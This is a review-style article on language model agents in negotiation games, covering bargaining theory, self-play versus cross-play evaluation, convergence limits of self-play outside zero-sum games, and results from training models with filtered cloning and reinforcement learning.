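# Language model agents in self-play negotiation: bargaining strength, search and belief tracking in zero-sum and non-zero-sum games

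## Bargaining games, payoffs and the two meanings of self-play

Negotiation is a search for an agreement that every party prefers to walking away. Economists have long studied its simplest form, bargaining between two parties, and game theorists have analyzed it mathematically since the 1940s. Artificial intelligence researchers study it because it requires both conversation and calculation, and because the outcome is easy to score by the price agreed or the points each side receives. Their recent experiments use language model agents, which are chatbot-style models that act over many turns toward a goal such as a good deal.

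Many of these experiments use self-play, in which copies of one model negotiate with each other. AlphaGo and its successors practised against themselves until they played board games far better than any human. In negotiation, unlike in Go, both sides can gain or both can end up with nothing, so the same method may not work. Researchers have also given the agents belief tracking, which estimates what the other side wants, and search, which simulates how the talks might continue before the agent commits to a message. How much these methods can achieve depends on the payoffs, so this section begins by describing the games.

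### Haggling over a price

The simplest bargaining game has a single issue, the price. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) uses the example of a house worth $20,000 to its buyer. Suppose the seller would accept no less than $15,000. These figures are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. A reservation value usually reflects what a party could get elsewhere. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of business-school negotiation cases for testing language models, starts from each side's "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" (BATNA), which is the payoff that side can secure if the talks fail.

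Any price between $15,000 and $20,000 leaves both parties better off than no sale. Their combined gain, called the surplus, is $5,000 at any of these prices. At $16,000 the buyer gains $4,000 and the seller $1,000; at $19,000 these gains are reversed. If the seller's minimum were $21,000, no price would suit both, and the right result would be no deal.

One of the *PieArena* cases, *Service Quote*, follows this pattern. A homeowner and a contractor negotiate the price of clearing storm debris, exchanging free-form messages for at most six rounds. Neither knows the other's limit, and if they don't agree, each falls back on their own alternative.

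### Deal or No Deal

Most real negotiations involve more than one issue, and the standard laboratory version comes from *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Two players see the same pool of five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls. Each player has a private list of what each type of item is worth to them, and the whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player. Every type has value for at least one player, and at least one type has value for both, so they cannot both score 10.

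The players chat in ordinary English until one declares a deal. Each then separately writes down who gets what. If the two versions match, each player scores the value of the items it receives. Otherwise both score zero. After ten turns the players may also give up and score zero. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) changes the ending slightly. A player ends the conversation by privately submitting a proposal for its own share, the other must respond with a proposal and no further talk, and the two shares must add up exactly to the pool.

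A pair can bargain sensibly for ten messages and still score zero at that last step because one player miscounts the balls. A low average score may therefore reflect poor bargaining or errors in keeping track of the items, so drawing conclusions about strategy requires checking the agreement rate first.

The examples that follow all use a pool of one book, two hats and three balls. Player A values the book at 1, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. Player B values the book at 4, each hat at 0 and each ball at 2. The whole pool is therefore worth 10 to each player, and there are 24 ways to divide it.

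Hats are worth nothing to B, so any division that gives B a hat wastes points. Once A has both hats, each further item is worth one point to A, but a ball is worth two points to B and the book is worth four. A should therefore ask for the balls first and the book last. Following that order gives the five Pareto-optimal deals, in which neither player can do better without the other doing worse. The table lists them along with one wasteful deal and the outcome of no deal.

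| A receives | A's points (X) | B's points (Y) | Total (X + Y) | A's lead (X − Y) | Product (X × Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hats | 6 | 10 | 16 | −4 | 60 |
| 2 hats, 1 ball | 7 | 8 | 15 | −1 | 56 |
| 2 hats, 2 balls | 8 | 6 | 14 | +2 | 48 |
| 2 hats, 3 balls | 9 | 4 | 13 | +5 | 36 |
| Everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 0 |
| 2 hats, book (wasteful) | 7 | 6 | 13 | +1 | 42 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

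### Creating value and claiming it

Suppose the players are about to settle on the wasteful deal, with A taking the hats and the book. If A gives B the book in exchange for one ball, A still has 7 points and B goes from 6 to 8. Negotiation teachers call this creating value. If A then persuades B to give up a second ball, A gains one point and B loses two, which they call claiming value. Schelling made the same distinction between the "efficiency" aspect of bargaining and its "distributional" aspect, in which more for one side means less for the other.

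Zhu and colleagues measure the two separately. Their "total pie" is the sum of both sides' gains over walking away, and a party's "pie share" is its fraction of that sum. At (7, 8), the players earn 15 of a possible 16 points, and A gets 47% of them. At (9, 4), A's share rises to 69%, but the total falls to 13. In the house sale, a dollar the buyer gives up is a dollar the seller gets, but here claiming more shrinks the total because the players value the balls differently. An agent that considers only its own share will not detect this loss.

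Pareto-optimality is a fairly weak test of a deal. All five deals pass it, including the one in which A takes everything and B gains nothing. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) offers the classic method for choosing among them. It sets the value of no deal at zero for both parties and lays down a few conditions for a reasonable outcome. No available deal should be better for both parties. Removing options that they would not have chosen should not change the outcome. If the situation is symmetrical, they should gain equally. The only outcome that meets these conditions is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. In the pool it is (6, 10), with a product of 60. In the house sale, where money can move freely between the parties, it gives each the same profit, at a price of $17,500.

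Nash made the strong assumption that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. In *Deal or No Deal*, preferences are secret and experimenters are looking for differences in skill, so the Nash solution works better as a reference point for judging deals than as a forecast of them.

Schelling doubted that logic alone could determine the outcome of a bargain. If both sides know the limits, at any proposed price at least one of them would have conceded more, and the other knows it. "There is no resting place," he wrote. He looked for the answer in tactics, above all in ways of visibly limiting one's own ability to concede. On this view, bargaining strength depends partly on what a party can make the other believe, which a formula based on the payoffs leaves out.

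### One payoff rule, from partners to rivals

The items, the talk and the matching proposals can all stay the same while the players' interests change completely. Liao and colleagues, who wanted to train a model under different incentives, did this with a single number, λ (lambda). If X is the value of player 1's items and Y the value of player 2's, the rewards are

R1 = X + λY and R2 = Y + λX, with λ anywhere from −1 to 1.

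The two rewards add up to (1 + λ)(X + Y). If λ is above −1, this sum grows with the total points, so the players have some common interest in a good deal. If λ is −1, the sum is always zero.

With λ = 1 both players receive X + Y, so the game is cooperative. The best result in the example pool is 16, which they get when A takes only the hats. A has no reason to want more or to hide anything. The only difficulty is that each player knows just half of the values that go into the total.

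Adding up points also assumes that a point is worth the same to both players. Nash's product does not require this assumption. If all of A's values were tripled, the deal with the highest total would become the one in which A takes the hats and all the balls (27 + 4 = 31, against 18 + 10 = 28 for the hats alone), but the deal with the highest product would stay the same.

With λ = 0, each player keeps its own points. This is the original game, which Liao and colleagues call semi-competitive and game theorists call mixed-motive, because the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Both want to avoid wasteful deals and scoring zero, but they disagree about which of the five efficient deals to pick. A prefers the bottom of the list and B the top.

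With λ = −1, a player's reward is its lead over the other player, so the game is zero-sum. In the example pool, no division produces equal scores. A's lead is five points for the book, if A gets it, plus three for each hat or ball A gets, minus ten. The closest this comes to zero is one point ahead or one point behind, so one player is behind in every possible deal. That player would rather have no deal, which is worth zero, and can always get it by submitting a proposal that doesn't match. Two competent players will therefore never agree. Other pools may allow an equal split, but that is also worth zero, so the players still gain nothing by agreeing.

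A player may also prefer a deal that wastes points. At λ = 0, giving A the hats and the book is worse overall than giving A the hats and a ball, since A gets 7 points either way and B gets fewer. At λ = −1, A prefers the hats and the book because B's lower score turns A's one-point deficit into a one-point lead. No deal can create joint value at this setting, since any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other.

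The change between these settings is gradual. At λ = −0.5, three of the five efficient deals still give both players more than zero. The deal with 9 points for A and 4 for B no longer does, because B's reward is now 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and neither does the deal in which A takes everything.

The meaning of a score also depends on λ. Liao and colleagues give the highest possible reward in a single game as 10 at λ = 0 and 19 at λ = 1. When scores are averaged over the study's pools and both seats, copies of one model could reach at most 7.5 at λ = 0 and 15 at λ = 1. At λ = −1, their average is zero however well they play.

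### Why haggling over a price is not zero-sum

Price bargaining is still often called "zero-sum". Zhu and colleagues use the term for *Service Quote* and for *Main Street*, a case about the sale of a small property. The label follows from their formal definition, under which a single-issue negotiation is constant-sum if the parties' utilities add up to the same figure at every possible agreement. The house sale meets that condition, since the parties divide $5,000 of surplus at any price in the range. But the definition covers only agreements, and the parties can also walk away. Their gains then add up to zero instead of $5,000, so the whole game is not zero-sum. Nash had described bargaining as a nonzero-sum game from the start.

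This affects how one should play. Suppose the seller asks $17,000, leaving the buyer a gain of $3,000. The buyer could insist on $16,000 and gain $4,000, at the risk that the seller leaves. Insisting has the higher expected gain only if the seller is more than 75% likely to give in. If the seller leaves, the buyer loses the $3,000 gain and the seller loses the $2,000 that a sale at $17,000 would have brought, whereas in a truly zero-sum game the buyer's loss would be the seller's gain. Each therefore has a reason to care whether the other is still willing to deal.

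Of the 89 *Main Street* sessions between business students and a language model, 7 ended without a sale even though some prices would have suited both sides. Haggling is zero-sum once a deal is certain, for instance when buyer and seller have already committed to trade and have only the price to settle. Before then, it is a mixed-motive game with a large element of conflict, and theorems about zero-sum games do not automatically apply.

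### Self-play as training and self-play as a test

Papers often use "self-play" for two different activities. Liao and colleagues use it both for the procedure in which copies of a model play each other and the better games become training data, and for the score that the finished model gets against its own copy. The first is self-play training, which changes the model. The second is better called mirror-play, Zhu and colleagues' term for having copies of a model play each other without training and recording how they do. Self-play training does not always involve two identical players throughout. Lewis and colleagues trained one agent while keeping its partner frozen as an earlier model, because the agents drifted away from human language when both kept learning.

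Mirror-play is a good test of whether a model can reach agreements and create value. If two copies regularly leave the book with a player who barely wants it, the failure is due to the model rather than a difficult opponent. But mirror-play reveals almost nothing about bargaining strength, because the model's average payoff over both seats is always half the total, however the two copies split it. A weak bargainer and a strong one therefore get the same average if their deals create the same total value.

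In the bargaining game of *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a tournament of 22 social games for language models, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of the tokens. It loses those tokens when it plays another model, but playing a copy would hide the loss because the same model would receive them.

To observe claiming, the experimenter needs cross-play, which pits different models, or separately trained agents, against each other. A model's score in cross-play depends on which opponents it meets, so He and colleagues have every model face a balanced set of the others, with no games between copies. Scores also depend on the role a model plays. In the example pool, the deal with the highest total gives B 10 points and A only 6, so a model that always played B would look like a good negotiator. Zhu and colleagues therefore have each pair of models meet six times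 in each arrangement of the roles and balance who speaks first. They run separate games against people to compare the models with trained human negotiators.

Cross-play matters even more for models trained through self-play than for untrained models, because two copies that practise together can settle into habits that work only between themselves. This happened to one of the models that Liao and colleagues trained. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares self-play training methods on games that include a negotiation over five types of resource. It tests the trained models against GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models, with the trained models playing first and second equally often. Without such tests, a higher score after training could mean that the model bargains better, or only that it has become easier for its own copy to deal with.

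## Why self-play is guaranteed in zero-sum games and not in others

Game theory explains why self-play training has worked so well in games such as Go and two-player poker, with an argument that has three premises:

1. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy secures a fixed payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent.
2. Equilibrium strategies from separate training runs can be mixed and matched without loss.
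3. The training method converges to an equilibrium.

An agent can learn alone and then play safely against strangers if self-play converges to an equilibrium and equilibrium strategies are safe and interchangeable. But convergence is uncertain even in zero-sum games, and in other games equilibrium strategies are in general neither safe nor interchangeable.

### Why an equilibrium strategy is safe

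A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. It is different from Nash's bargaining solution. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to pick each move with probability one third, and the value of the game is zero.

Suppose an equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of v. If player 1 keeps playing the equilibrium strategy, player 2 cannot gain by switching to another one. In a zero-sum game, player 2 gains only what player 1 loses, so no reply can push player 1 below v. Player 1's strategy therefore guarantees at least v against any opponent, including ones player 1 has never met. The players can also use strategies from different equilibria, because player 1's strategy still keeps player 1's payoff at v or above and player 2's keeps it at v or below, so the payoff is exactly v.

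MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, define a strategy's "vulnerability" as its payoff against its training partners minus the worst payoff it could get against new opponents. Vulnerability is zero for an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. The proof relies on the fact that an opponent's mistakes can never lower the player's payoff. It fails when the players have some interests in common, because a bad reply can then hurt them both.

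The safety guarantee is also weak. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random breaks even against an expert, but also against a person who always picks rock. In *Deal or No Deal* at λ = −1, where each player's reward is its lead over the other, the value is zero because either player can block a deal. An agent that always claims the whole pool is useless as a negotiator, but it secures that value because it either blocks the deal or gets everything.

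### Self-play can go round in circles

An agent that learns rock-paper-scissors by beating its latest copy will move from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Learning in smaller steps doesn't necessarily stop the cycling. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) simulated two players that gradually shifted toward the moves that had been paying off. They started close to equilibrium, but a standard measure of their distance from it grew from 0.036 to 1.2 over 2,000 steps. A graph of their scores would have stayed flat, because the two strategies were rotating together.

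Averaging over the whole run often solves this. In fictitious play, each player responds to the other's average behaviour so far. Garrido-Merchán ran it for 20,000 steps on matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. Each player's average came to 50.25% heads, almost exactly the equilibrium. But at every step each player chose one definite side, and an opponent who knew which could have won every time. An engineer who keeps only the final version of such an agent therefore gets one that is very easy to beat. Some newer algorithms make the final version converge as well, for example by pulling it toward a slowly changing reference strategy.

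Self-play with neural networks can also cycle instead of reaching an equilibrium. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) describes a game called Lava World, where the equilibrium requires an adversary to vary a hidden goal unpredictably, but self-play produced nearly fixed choices that kept cycling. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess and Go, but can oscillate when players hide information, as in poker. Negotiators hide their limits and preferences, so even a zero-sum negotiation is more like poker than chess in this respect.

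An agent that trains only against its latest version may also forget how to beat older ones. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, therefore store past versions of a language model and sometimes use one as its opponent. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its better games for up to ten rounds, a much cruder method than the algorithms with convergence proofs. It brought no improvement against GPT-4 at λ = −1, the only setting where the minimax guarantee could apply.

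The guarantee also requires exactly two players. MacQueen and Wright give an example in which two rivals can attack each other or a third player, who can defend or relax. While the rivals fight each other, relaxing is an equilibrium choice for the third player. If both rivals then attack that player, it loses to both, even though the payoffs add up to a constant. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) tested several self-play methods on two simple zero-sum games with more than two players, and none reliably avoided a loss in the worst case.

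### Two pairs that each get it right

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) points out that purely zero-sum conflicts between two parties are rare in real life. Most bargaining is mixed-motive, and a simple game shows what goes wrong there. Two players each demand a share of 10 points without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. The rules call one player the "first speaker", but this label doesn't affect the payoffs.

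Any two demands that add up to exactly 10 form an equilibrium. If one player asks for 3, for example, the other's best reply is to ask for 7. Both players demanding 10 is also an equilibrium, even though both get nothing, because a player facing a demand of 10 gets zero whatever they ask for.

Suppose one agent learns in self-play that the first speaker takes 7 and the second takes 3, while another learns to ask for 5 in either role.

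| First speaker | Second speaker | Demands | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–3 agent | its copy | 7 + 3 | 7 and 3 | 10 |
| 5–5 agent | its copy | 5 + 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| 7–3 agent | 5–5 agent | 7 + 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 5–5 agent | 7–3 agent | 5 + 3 | 5 and 3 | 8 |

Each agent and its copy together earn the full 10 points, but in cross-play the average total drops to 4. Averaged over the two roles, the 7–3 agent's score falls from 5 points to 1.5 and the 5–5 agent's from 5 to 2.5. More self-play would not help, since both agents already do as well as possible with their copies.

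No demand is safe either. A partner who asks for 10 leaves the other player with zero, so the most a player can guarantee is what they would get by walking away. By MacQueen and Wright's measure, a first speaker who has learned to ask for 7 has a vulnerability of 7.

Real negotiators can revise their demands after hearing the other side's, so conversation should prevent some of these failures. But an agent trained only against a copy of itself has had little reason to learn to adjust its demands this way.

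When a game has several equilibria, players may not learn to play a good one. Game theorists call the question of which one they reach equilibrium selection. Garrido-Merchán works through the stag hunt, in which two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt the stag. Hunting hare always earns 3, and hunting the stag alone earns 1. If learners occasionally choose at random, they almost always end up hunting hare as the randomness fades. Hare is safer if the partner might make a mistake, but both hunters would be better off with the stag. Reaching any equilibrium is a good result in a two-player zero-sum game, because all equilibria there have the same value, but in a mixed-motive or cooperative game it may be a poor one.

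### Conventions that strangers do not share

When partners need to make the same arbitrary choice, such as which side of the road to drive on, they need a convention. Self-play is good at creating conventions but gives agents no reason to prefer ones that a stranger could guess. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with ten levers, nine worth 1 point and one worth 0.9. Two players score only if they pull the same lever. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they are worth more, but two agents from separate runs will match only about one time in nine. Self-play avoids the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that strangers could both single out.

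The same problem occurs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and exchange a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Agents trained with one self-play method averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of that method. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. A different self-play agent scored about 21 with agents from other runs of its own method, but 9.15 with members of a board game club. An agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions scored 15.75 with the same people. Cross-play between separate runs of one method is therefore an easier test than play with people.

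The pattern recurs in Overcooked, a game where players cook together in a shared kitchen. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) cites results for a newer version, Overcooked V2. On one kitchen layout, self-play agents averaged 172 with their own partners and 36 with agents from other runs. On another, the score fell from 145 to −81. Diplomacy is closer to negotiation, since its players compete for territory but also need allies. MacQueen and Wright mention a self-play agent for the version without messages, which did well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like players.

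Words are conventions too. If an agent's only listener is its copy and its reward depends only on the deal, the meaning of a phrase can change without reducing the reward, provided both copies change together. Researchers call this language drift. Liao and colleagues describe earlier agents that developed codes people could not interpret, and note that drift can occur even when training begins with human dialogue. Lewis and colleagues had countered it by alternating self-play with further training on human conversations and by freezing one partner. Later researchers penalised models for diverging too far from a model trained on human text.

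The changes in Liao and colleagues' own models were milder. In the mixed-motive game, dialogues became shorter over the rounds of training and the models used fewer distinct words. In the cooperative game, dialogues became longer and the vocabulary did not shrink. People could still make deals with both models.

### Is a language model one player or a population?

That result is surprising after so many failures with new partners. Liao and colleagues offer a possible explanation, the population hypothesis. A language model has learned from text by many people and can imitate different ones in different contexts, so two copies in conversation might be more like two different people than one player facing itself. Self-play would then work like population play, in which an agent trains with many different partners and cannot rely on the habits of any one of them. They also suggest two simpler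 explanations: ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, or better language models may generalise well from the games they train on.

Even training with a population of partners does not reliably teach an agent to play well with unfamiliar ones. Hu and colleagues did not get high cross-play scores when they tried it in Hanabi. On the Overcooked layout where ordinary self-play's score fell from 172 to 36, a population method called Fictitious Co-Play scored 22 with its own partners and 1 with others.

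It is also doubtful that learning from similar text gives models the same conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. The light would be a perfect signal if both knew which animal it stood for, but they have not agreed on this, so showing Bob the animal is the better choice.

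In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for the cat and GPT-5.2 read it as the dog, and each had concluded that its own reading was the usual or natural one. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy didn't give them an agreed signal, and it made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 had been paying to show the animal about 75% of the time, but after being told this it paid only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob couldn't tell which animal it was.

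Chirra and colleagues got much better results from newer models under more favourable conditions. They asked each model to write a program that would play well with unfamiliar partners, and gave it up to two hours to test the program against itself and revise it. On the same Overcooked layout, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with themselves and 196 with programs from its other runs. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together, though the researchers acknowledge that shared knowledge from pretraining may have helped. These results are encouraging for the population hypothesis, but they depended on the instruction. When the models were asked for the highest possible self-play score instead, their programs became less compatible with those from other runs, and the gap was larger for more capable models.

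Training can also erode social habits a model has picked up from people. Piche and colleagues trained several open models with standard reinforcement learning on three games that reward selfishness in the short run and cooperation in the long run. Two of the games involved dividing items or coins. The models initially leaned toward cooperation, but their average rewards settled at the level of greedy play, which leaves both sides worse off than cooperation would.

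The "too few rounds" explanation seems at least as plausible as the population hypothesis, given these findings and the fact that the cooperative model's scores with people had begun to fall before the tenth round in Liao and colleagues' experiment. Longer training, with cross-play tests along the way, would help distinguish the two explanations.

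## What self-play training teaches a language model negotiator

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to imitate human *Deal or No Deal* conversations, then trained them further through self-play. They used REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a network's choices more likely after a high score and less likely after a low one. By 2023, chat models could play bargaining games without any such training. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tried to improve these models by changing only the prompt. Two models haggled over a price while a third acted as critic, and one player then tried again with the earlier games and the critic's advice in its prompt. Only the stronger models got better prices this way. Because the weights never changed, a model kept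 what it had learned only while the earlier games and advice were in its prompt.

### Ten rounds of copying the better games

Liao and colleagues did change the weights. Their method, filtered behaviour cloning, trains a model to imitate its own more successful games:

1. Two copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games of *Deal or No Deal*. Each copy sees the rules and its own item values.
2. Each game produces two transcripts, one from each player's side, and each transcript carries that player's reward.
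3. The researchers average all 1,000 rewards and keep only the transcripts that scored above the average.
4. They fine-tune the model on the transcripts they kept.
5. The new model plays against its own copy, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds.

The prompt contained no example conversations, because in early tests the model copied them too closely. If the players in an example revealed exactly what each item was worth to them, the model did the same, even when this was a bad idea.

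The filter selects for different things as training goes on. In the mixed-motive game (λ = 0), the untrained model averaged 0.4 points and reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games (about 34 of 500). Scores are whole numbers, so a single point was enough to beat the average and pass the filter. The first round could therefore teach the model little except how to finish a game with a deal. Once the average approached 6, a transcript needed at least 6 points to be kept. After a 9–4 split, the filter would keep the transcript of the player with 9 points and drop the other, so the later rounds rewarded claiming a larger share.

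The method also needs some successes to start from. Liao and colleagues tried two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, but these scored above zero too rarely to improve even in the first round.

For the tests with people, the researchers hired 60 crowd workers, paid them mostly by the point and collected 1,175 games. The table shows results before and after training. The last column divides the Pareto-optimal rate by the agreement rate, which gives the share of agreed deals where neither player could have scored more without the other scoring less.

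| Game and partner | Average score | Games with a deal | Games with a Pareto-optimal deal | Pareto-optimal share of deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-motive, own copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 2.2% → 46.0% | 32% → 48% |
| Mixed-motive, people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% | 8.9% → 49.0% | 67% → 64% |
| Cooperative, own copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% | 85% → 98% |
| Cooperative, people | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% | 50% → 59% |

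Scores rose a great deal with training. By comparison, when Liao and colleagues had untrained GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time, play with a copy of itself, it averaged only 4.3 and 8.8. The untrained GPT-3.5 did better with people than with itself in the cooperative game because people helped it get past its mistakes, for example by suggesting which items to propose. They had less reason to help in the mixed-motive game.

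The average score with people peaked at 11.6 partway through training. After ten rounds, the pairs agreed in only 64% of games. A game yields at most about 15 points, so the final average was roughly 10 or lower.

### More deals, but hardly better ones

Most of the improvement came from reaching agreement more often. In the mixed-motive game, the trained model averaged 5.8 points per game with a copy of itself, or about 6 points per deal. The untrained model averaged 0.4 points per game but reached a deal in only 6.8% of games. Its deals were therefore worth about as much, between 5 and 6.6 points each, depending on how the 0.4 was rounded.

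After ten rounds, the model's deals earned six points on average, only a little better than random deals and a little worse than Pareto-optimal deals picked at random. Dividing a pool at random gives each player 5 points on average, because every division has a mirror image in which the players swap shares. The average over all Pareto-optimal deals in the study is 6.6, and the best possible average is 7.5.

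Liao and colleagues tested this more directly by correlating each game's score with the number of training rounds the model had completed. When the model played the mixed-motive game with people, the correlation was 0.29, but it fell to −0.04 when they removed games that ended without a deal. Training made a deal with a person more likely but had no visible effect on how many points the model got from it. When the model played its own copy, the correlation fell only from 0.44 to 0.34, so the copies also learned to make somewhat better deals with each other. Similarly, the table shows that the share of deals that were Pareto-optimal rose from 32% to 48% between copies and stayed at about two thirds with people, although the figures from before training rest on very few deals.

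The authors credit the gains to better rule-following. The untrained model submitted invalid proposals, tried to talk and propose in the same turn, or invented items. The game software caught at least one formatting or rule error in 14% of that model's mixed-motive games and 56% of its cooperative ones. After five errors in a row, the software ended the game with zero points for both players. After training, errors occurred in fewer than 1% of games. GPT-4, used as an annotator, also flagged far fewer messages that contradicted the game or the player's earlier statements.

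A comparison with ordinary imitation supports this explanation. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 on 300 successful human games from Lewis and colleagues' data. Without self-play, this model averaged 5.3 points with a copy of itself and 4.8 with people, close to what ten rounds of self-play had achieved. Self-play therefore probably taught mainly how to play properly, as the human examples did.

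Adding self-play to training on human examples helped at first. After two rounds, the model averaged 5.7 points with people, the best mixed-motive result of any model trained on human examples, but after a third round it slipped to 5.5. A model that started from GPT-4's games instead of human ones dropped much further in its third round, from 5.8 points with people to 3.6. Its score with a copy of itself only fell from 5.8 to 5.6, so anyone tracking that score alone would have missed the drop.

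The model's near-perfect results in the cooperative game still leave room for improvement. Almost 90% of the games between copies ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, but the average reward was 12.1 out of a possible 15. Many of the deals must therefore have been Pareto-optimal without having the highest total. In the example pool, giving everything to player A is one such deal.

### A private code in the zero-sum game

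In the zero-sum game (λ = −1), few games ended with a positive reward for either player, so Liao and colleagues also kept transcripts with a reward of zero if the players had reached a valid agreement. Over the rounds, copies of the model agreed with each other more and more often. But the model showed no significant improvement in 100 games per round against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it failed to reach agreement with people about 95% of the time.

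The transcripts showed that this happened because the model had learned to submit the other player's share of the items in its final proposal instead of its own.

Suppose the players have agreed that A takes both hats and one ball, leaving the book and two balls for B. If A has the inverted habit, it submits "one book, two balls". If B is a copy of A, it submits "two hats, one ball". The two proposals add up to the pool, so this counts as a deal, even though each player gets what the other was meant to have. If B is instead a person who follows the rules, B also submits "one book, two balls". Together they claim two books and no hats, which doesn't match the pool, so both score zero.

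Self-play agents developed similar conventions in Hanabi, but this one came from a language model that knew how people talk. Liao and colleagues attribute it to the shortage of successful games. When only a few transcripts pass the filter, those containing a strange habit that happens to produce agreements can make up a large part of the next round's training data. They conclude that the method is safe only if the starting model already succeeds fairly often, and for the right reasons.

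The added filter rule probably also contributed. At λ = −1, competent players lose nothing by failing to agree. By keeping every agreement, the researchers rewarded agreement when the game does not, which made the agreement rate a poor measure of how well the model was playing.

### Paying the model for the price it gets

Filtered behaviour cloning discards every bad game, so the model never learns what to avoid. The method also treats a 6-point transcript the same as a 10-point one. In 2026, several groups switched to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program computes the reward from the outcome, so no human or model has to judge the conversation. Bargaining suits this approach because a price is easy to check.

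Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

When the budget is above the cost, R is the share of the surplus that the buyer captures. One test item was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24. Before training, the model opened at $50, received a counteroffer of $60 and immediately raised its offer to its $56 limit, which earned a reward of zero. After training, it opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought the cologne for $30. Its reward was 26 / 32.76, or about 0.79.

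When the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, no price suits both sides. The researchers' software stops the seller from selling below cost, so any deal would exceed the buyer's budget and give the buyer a negative reward. Walking away earns zero, and proposing a price above the budget ends the game with a reward of −1. The buyer can therefore learn that making no deal is sometimes best.

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model negotiate for the same item several times. It then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to how far its result is above or below the group's average. Each training step covered 64 products, with eight attempts at each.

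The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases over 60 training steps. At first its opening offers dropped quickly, which brought better prices. By about step 12 the offers were so low that the seller often walked away, and the average reward stalled. From step 20 the buyer opened a little higher and closed more deals. After step 30 its opening offers dropped again, but this time the buyer kept the seller talking for longer and closed about 90% of the feasible deals.

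After training, the buyer closed 92% of deals on products it had not seen in training, up from 73%, and captured 84% of the surplus in those deals, up from 24%. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from earlier in 2026, also closed 92% of deals as the buyer but captured only 44% of the surplus.

This was not self-play in the full sense. The seller was a copy of the buyer's starting model and stayed frozen throughout. Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to growing powers of persuasion, but the buyer may instead have learned how far this particular seller would give way. A test with GPT-5.4 as the seller, which the buyer had never met, helps to separate the two. The trained buyer's share of the surplus fell to 41%, but GPT-5.4's own share as a buyer fell even more steeply, to 18%, so most of that drop probably reflects a tougher seller. The ability to close deals transferred less well. The trained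 buyer's deal rate fell from 92% to 75%, while GPT-5.4's remained at 91%. (The figures for this test are rough. The reported reward equals the share of surplus in completed deals, which cannot be right if a quarter of the talks failed and earned nothing.)

### Holding out and closing the deal

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained models first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning undid much of the effect of imitation. Their models also haggle over a price, with up to ten rounds of offers and messages. In about a third of the cases, no price suits both sides.

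In the first stage, Bergemann and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, negotiate with a copy of itself, then fine-tuned two smaller Qwen3 models (8 and 14 billion parameters) on a filtered set of the transcripts. The smaller models were learning from another model's self-play, so this stage is closer to imitating a teacher than to practicing. In the second stage, each model bargained against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1, and learned through GRPO. They kept the opponent fixed partly because two models that learn together can develop degenerate habits.

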